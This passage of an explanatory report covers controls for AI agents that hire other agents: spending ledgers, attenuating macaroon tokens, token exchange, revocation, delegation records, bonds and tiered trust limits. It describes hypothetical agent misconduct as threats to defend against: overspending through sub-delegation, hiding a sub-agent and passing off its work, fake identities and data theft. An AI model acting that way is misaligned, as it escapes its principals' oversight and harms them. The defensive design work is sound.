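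The total holds only if every agent uses the ledger. Step 3 enforces this by requiring a code for each payment, but an agent with a card whose issuer does not require codes can spend outside the ledger. The ledger is also a single point of failure, and whoever runs it learns what every supplier charges. If all payments go through one firm, that firm can keep the running total itself, as an AP2 credential provider could keep a record of used mandates.

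The company does not need a ledger for work it buys at a fixed price. If the food agent's operator agrees to supply all the food for $2,000 and pays its own suppliers, the operator bears the cost of any overspending, however many agents it hires. Much ordinary subcontracting works this way. A fixed price is less useful when nobody knows the price in advance, and it does not control what the subcontractors do with the guests' data.

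### Tokens that can only shrink

Software often proves its permissions by presenting an access token, a piece of data that states or refers to them. If the company's agent gave all five subcontractors a copy of its own token, each would have all the agent's permissions. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs, such as permission to read one folder but not change it. They suggest basing the tokens on macaroons or biscuits, two existing designs that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them.

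Macaroons rely on a function, *H*, that turns a secret and a piece of text into a code. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the secret. For the conference, a macaroon could work like this:

1. The payment firm writes a token that says "conference, at most $10,000, until Friday". It uses a secret key, *K*, to calculate the code *s*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*K*, token), and gives the token and the code to the company's agent.
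2. The company's agent adds the restriction "food only, at most $2,000" and calculates *s*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, restriction). It gives the food agent the longer token and *s*<sub>1</sub>, but keeps *s*<sub>0</sub>.
3. The food agent adds "bread only, at most $400, until noon today" and calculates *s*<sub>2</sub> from *s*<sub>1</sub> in the same way. It gives the result to a bread agent.
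4. The bread agent presents the token and *s*<sub>2</sub> to the payment firm. The firm starts from *K*, recalculates each code and compares the last one with *s*<sub>2</sub>. If they match, it checks the purchase against all the restrictions.

The bread agent's limit is the lowest figure in the token, $400. The agent cannot remove that restriction without *s*<sub>1</sub>, which it cannot work out from *s*<sub>2</sub>. It could add "at most $5,000", but the $400 limit would still apply. Biscuit tokens achieve a similar result with public-key signatures, so a service can verify one without knowing the issuer's secret.

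These tokens limit each agent but not the total. The food agent could give $400 tokens to 25 agents instead of five, and every token would be valid. It could also pass on its full $2,000 limit to each one. The $250,000 problem can therefore still occur even if no token has a higher limit than the one it came from. The payment firm also needs to keep a running total for the job and another for the food agent's branch.

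The restrictions must also refer to something that software can look up, such as an amount, a folder or a time. A payment firm, for example, may not be able to tell whether a purchase counts as bread. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting which resources an agent can use and treating instructions in ordinary language only as a supplement. It suggests that a language model could translate a user's wishes into fixed rules for the user to approve, but leaves testing how reliable these translations are to future work.

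South and colleagues apply the same idea when one agent hires another. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes the limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies that it interprets them as read-only access to two columns of a transaction table. The user or the first agent then approves this interpretation, and it goes into a log. This could reveal a misunderstanding early. But if the accounting agent runs on another company's systems, that company may have to enforce the limits, and South and colleagues acknowledge that its reliability then becomes critical.

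### Token exchange, expiry and revocation

An agent can add a restriction to a macaroon without contacting anybody, which is fast but leaves the issuer unaware of the new subcontractor. The alternative is token exchange, in which a program presents one token to a security service and receives a different one in return, as Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* explains. The internet standard RFC 8693 defines the procedure. The service can issue a narrower token, record the handover or refuse it.

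With 30 handovers, this means 30 requests to the service. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes avoiding the repeated requests by authorizing a lead agent and its sub-agents as a group. The IETF develops internet standards, but anyone can submit a draft to it, so a draft is only a proposal. Group permission makes sense for agents that one company runs together. It is riskier for a subcontractor that has just joined the job, because the service would no longer check each new agent separately.

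Another draft submitted to the IETF would have the last service in the chain verify every token in order, along with every restriction the agents added. The agent would also have to prove that it holds a secret key tied to the last token, so a thief who copied only the token could not use it.

Tokens should stop working when the job ends or something goes wrong. South and colleagues propose a user-signed delegation token that refers to both the user's identity and the agent's. It should include an expiry time or a location where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

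Expiry is simple to enforce because a service only has to check the time. If the bread agent's token lasts five minutes, no service will accept it after that. But an hour-long job would then need 12 tokens per agent, or 360 for all 30 agents.

Revocation works sooner, but only if the services are notified. Suppose the company discovers at 10:00 that the food agent is buying from a fraudulent supplier and revokes its token. The five tokens the food agent made from it should stop working too. A payment firm can recognize these macaroons because they all contain the food agent's restriction. But if the firm updates its list of revoked tokens every ten minutes, the bread agent may be able to keep spending until almost 10:10.

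Tomašev and colleagues want software to revoke tokens along the whole chain if it detects suspicious behavior or an agent's reputation suddenly drops. This would be faster than waiting for a person to do it, but a false alarm about the food agent would stop five other agents too. Revocation also cannot recover money an agent has spent or delete data it has copied.

### Tracing who hired whom

To stop the right branch, the company has to know which agent hired the one causing trouble. An RFC 8693 token can name the current agent and, nested inside that entry, the agents before it. The IETF's *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) would add an ordered record of every delegation. In an earlier version, *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), a server checks and signs each entry before it is passed on with the token, so an agent could not invent an approval the server never gave.

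Oleria, which sells software for managing access, points out that the record of a job like the conference is a tree, and that one agent can break it by not recording whom it is acting for. If the food agent did this, the payment firm might see a $400 purchase for the conference but not know which of the five branches it belonged to, and the company might have to stop all five.

JPMorganChase recommends that firms keep enough information to reconstruct who authorized an important action, within what limits, and how that authority changed along the chain. It notes that a firm using another company's agent may depend on that company for this information. It also says that many practices for governing agents are still new and that firms do not apply them uniformly.

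Suppliers may have good reasons to withhold a subcontractor's name. The food agent's operator, for example, may fear that the company will buy directly from the bread supplier next time. As with sub-delegation in the EU, a token could identify a subcontractor by a code that only its hirer can match to a name.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the food agent monitor the bread agent and send the company a signed report. The company would then judge how well the food agent monitors others, perhaps with an outside certifier's help. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that it is accurate, and the food agent's operator has a reason to speak well of suppliers it chose.

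An agent can also leave a subcontractor out of the record. The bread agent might send its task to another agent by e-mail and present the result as its own work. The hidden agent could not spend the conference budget without a token, so the record of payments would still be fairly complete. But the hidden agent could read whatever the bread agent sent it, and neither the company nor the food agent would know.

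### What A2A provides and what remains a proposal

Google's 2025 edition of the A2A specification already required a hired agent's server to authenticate every request, and left the parties to arrange how the client got its login details. Version 1.0 lets operators sign their cards, but Ghumare stresses that the hirer must still decide whether to trust the organization behind the signature.

A2A also lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization. If the bread agent needs another $300, it can pause its task and ask the food agent. The food agent can pause its own task and ask the company's agent, which can ask a manager. Ghumare advises sending any resulting credential through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent in the messages. By contrast, MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, documents a gateway policy that by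 default looks for a second token in the message body. This is convenient for a single handover but could expose the token if an agent forwards the whole message.

A2A has no standard way to express what the manager has approved, such as "bread only, at most $400, until noon today". According to the current draft quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the protocol "does not define the scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of such an authorization, and leaves these to the agent's operator, the credential's issuer or an extension to the protocol. The draft does warn agents not to treat the pause itself as permission, or to assume that a credential for one request covers later ones.

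| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Authenticated requests, signed cards and pauses for authorization | Part of A2A |
| Token exchange under RFC 8693 | An existing internet standard |
| Macaroons and biscuits | Existing designs, which Tomašev and colleagues propose using between agents |
| Delegation tokens signed by the user | A proposal by South and colleagues |
| A signed record of the whole chain | An IETF draft |
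| Automatic revocation along the chain | A proposal by Tomašev and colleagues |
| One spending ledger for agents from many companies | Not part of A2A |

Much of the basic technology exists. In *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman and Lombardo (2026) want to see how far existing standards can go before anyone writes new ones. The harder problem is getting companies to recognize each other's tokens. Within one company, every service can trust the same server. A draft submitted to the IETF proposes short-lived signed tokens for tracing chains of A2A agents, but the system it builds on was designed for programs inside a trusted domain. The restaurant, its supplier and an unknown wholesaler share no such domain.

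### What can replace due diligence?

A token can limit what a subcontractor does but cannot show whether the subcontractor is competent or honest. Nobody can investigate that in two seconds, but an agent can look up the result of an earlier investigation, much as a broker's software looks up a credit limit.

The simplest version is a list of operators that the company has approved. Checking it takes almost no time and requires no judgment by a language model. The list should identify each operator by the key it uses to sign its cards, because Ghumare describes an attack in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the network address. Somebody must also keep the list up to date, since an operator that passed review in January may have switched to a different model by March.

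Certification would let many companies share the cost of one investigation. A testing firm could examine the bread agent and issue a signed certificate for other agents to verify. The A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* already lets a hired agent request signed credentials from its client during a task, but due diligence on a subcontractor requires the client to check the hired agent. A certificate also shows only what the tester examined at the time, and the client would be taking someone else's word, which the SEC did not let brokers do.

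A hirer could also consult an agent's record on past jobs, but an operator can easily build a good record. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent could accept only easy tasks, or that one operator could create many identities and have them praise each other. After 200 perfect one-dollar jobs, an agent might get a $5,000 job and disappear with the money.

Deposits make misconduct expensive even for an operator without a reputation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a subcontractor put up a bond before it starts and that its payment stay in escrow until somebody has verified the work, so an operator that delivers nothing isn't paid. A hirer that challenges the result must put up a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel decides it.

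A deposit may still be too small to prevent other kinds of harm. One sample bid in the paper offers to do a task for $5 with a bond of 50 cents. This is only an illustration, but at the same rate the bond on a $400 task would be $40. Suppose the operator could sell the conference guest list for $1,000 and has a 50% chance of getting caught. If losing the deposit is its only punishment, the deposit must be more than $2,000 to make the theft unprofitable. In general, it must exceed

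*G* / *q*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating and *q* is the chance of getting caught. A $2,000 deposit for a $400 job would exclude many honest small operators, especially if they had to tie up that much money for every job. And if the hirer discovers the theft after the time for disputes has passed, the operator loses only its reputation.

Insurance would spread the cost, because an operator could pay a small premium instead of a large deposit. An insurer would have its own money at risk, so it would have a reason to investigate operators and limit what they may do. But it would need data on how often agents cause losses, and little exists yet. It would also need to track each agent's total exposure, because a $10,000 policy would not cover the losses if the agent took on 25 jobs of that size at once and failed at all of them.

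Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Since an agent has no legal standing, only its operator could pay. If the company has vetted the food agent's operator and that operator accepts full liability, the company needs to know much less about the bread agent. This is the closest of the proposals to the SEC's approach, in which the gatekeeper stays responsible for a task it has handed over. A firebreak works only if the operator can afford to pay for the damage.

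### Agents that relay and agents that replan

Some agents do little more than pass a task on, and repeating every check for them would be wasteful. The SEC's partial exemption for routing brokers suggests requiring fewer checks of agents that forward a task without making a new decision about it.

Suppose the bread agent orders 80 rolls from a bakery chain. The chain's agent forwards every order unchanged to the branch nearest the delivery address. This is relaying, because a fixed rule determines the destination and the order stays the same. Software can confirm this by comparing the order before and after forwarding and checking the branch against the rule. It should still look for duplicates, as routing brokers must.

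Now suppose the nearest branch has run out of rolls, and the chain's agent switches to a different product from another bakery, sandwiches containing nuts, at the same price. The order would pass the spending check but could endanger a guest with an allergy. An agent that changes its plan like this should face the full set of checks, including whether the change still fits the original request.

Many agents built on language models probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because they tend to rewrite tasks in their own words. An agent that summarizes "no more than $400" as "about $400" has changed the limit. The safest rule would be to treat any rewritten task as a new decision, unless the original restrictions are attached in a form the agent cannot change. The exemption would therefore apply mainly to simple forwarding programs and save less work than it first appears to.

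Tomašev and colleagues warn that when agents relay tasks without question, an ambiguity the first agent missed can pass down the whole chain, with each agent assuming the request is acceptable. The researchers want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. An agent could do this without losing the exemption, since refusing a task or asking about it adds nothing new to the order.

### Would approved lists end open subcontracting?

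If agents could hire only approved firms, they would lose much of the benefit of an open network. In the restaurant example, the one supplier with the missing ingredient might be a farm that nobody had reviewed. New operators could not get work without approval, and might not get approval without a record of past work. Only large firms could afford a review for every customer's list. A2A would then mostly connect companies that already knew each other, and those companies could work together without letting agents choose subcontractors at runtime.

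This is a serious objection to a single list that either admits an agent or excludes it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest varying an agent's powers with how far the hirer trusts it. Agents with little trust would face caps on the value of their transactions and mandatory oversight, and those with a strong reputation would have more freedom. For the conference, the company might set limits like these:

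| What the hirer knows | Limit per agent | Access to guests' data |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the card is validly signed | $50 | None |
| An independent tester has certified the agent | $400 | None |
| The company has reviewed the operator | $2,000 | Only what the task needs |

The unknown farm could now sell the restaurant $50 of tomatoes, and a bad delivery would cost little. But a cap on each agent does not limit the total. If all 25 agents at the end of the chain were unknown, they could spend $1,250 between them, and one dishonest operator with 200 identities could take the whole $10,000. The company would also need a combined limit for all unknown agents, say $500, and a ledger to enforce it.

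*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments and other commitments by agents, turns some of Tomašev and colleagues' ideas into eight fixed checks and a queue for human review. The queue could handle cases that exceed a subcontractor's limit. If the restaurant needed $300 of tomatoes from the farm, its manager could approve that one purchase without adding the farm to a permanent list.

Varying the limits works well for purchases, where a small limit means a small loss. It works less well for information, because disclosing one medical record can do serious harm and an agent may not be able to do useful work with half of it. Unknown agents would probably have to stay out of such tasks, so access to that work would still depend on lists or certificates.

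Companies that set strict limits may also lose business to those that do not. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive checks to offer lower prices or faster service. They therefore want mandatory minimum checks for tasks such as making financial transactions and handling health data. In 2010, Wedbush made a similar argument for universal checks on brokers' orders.
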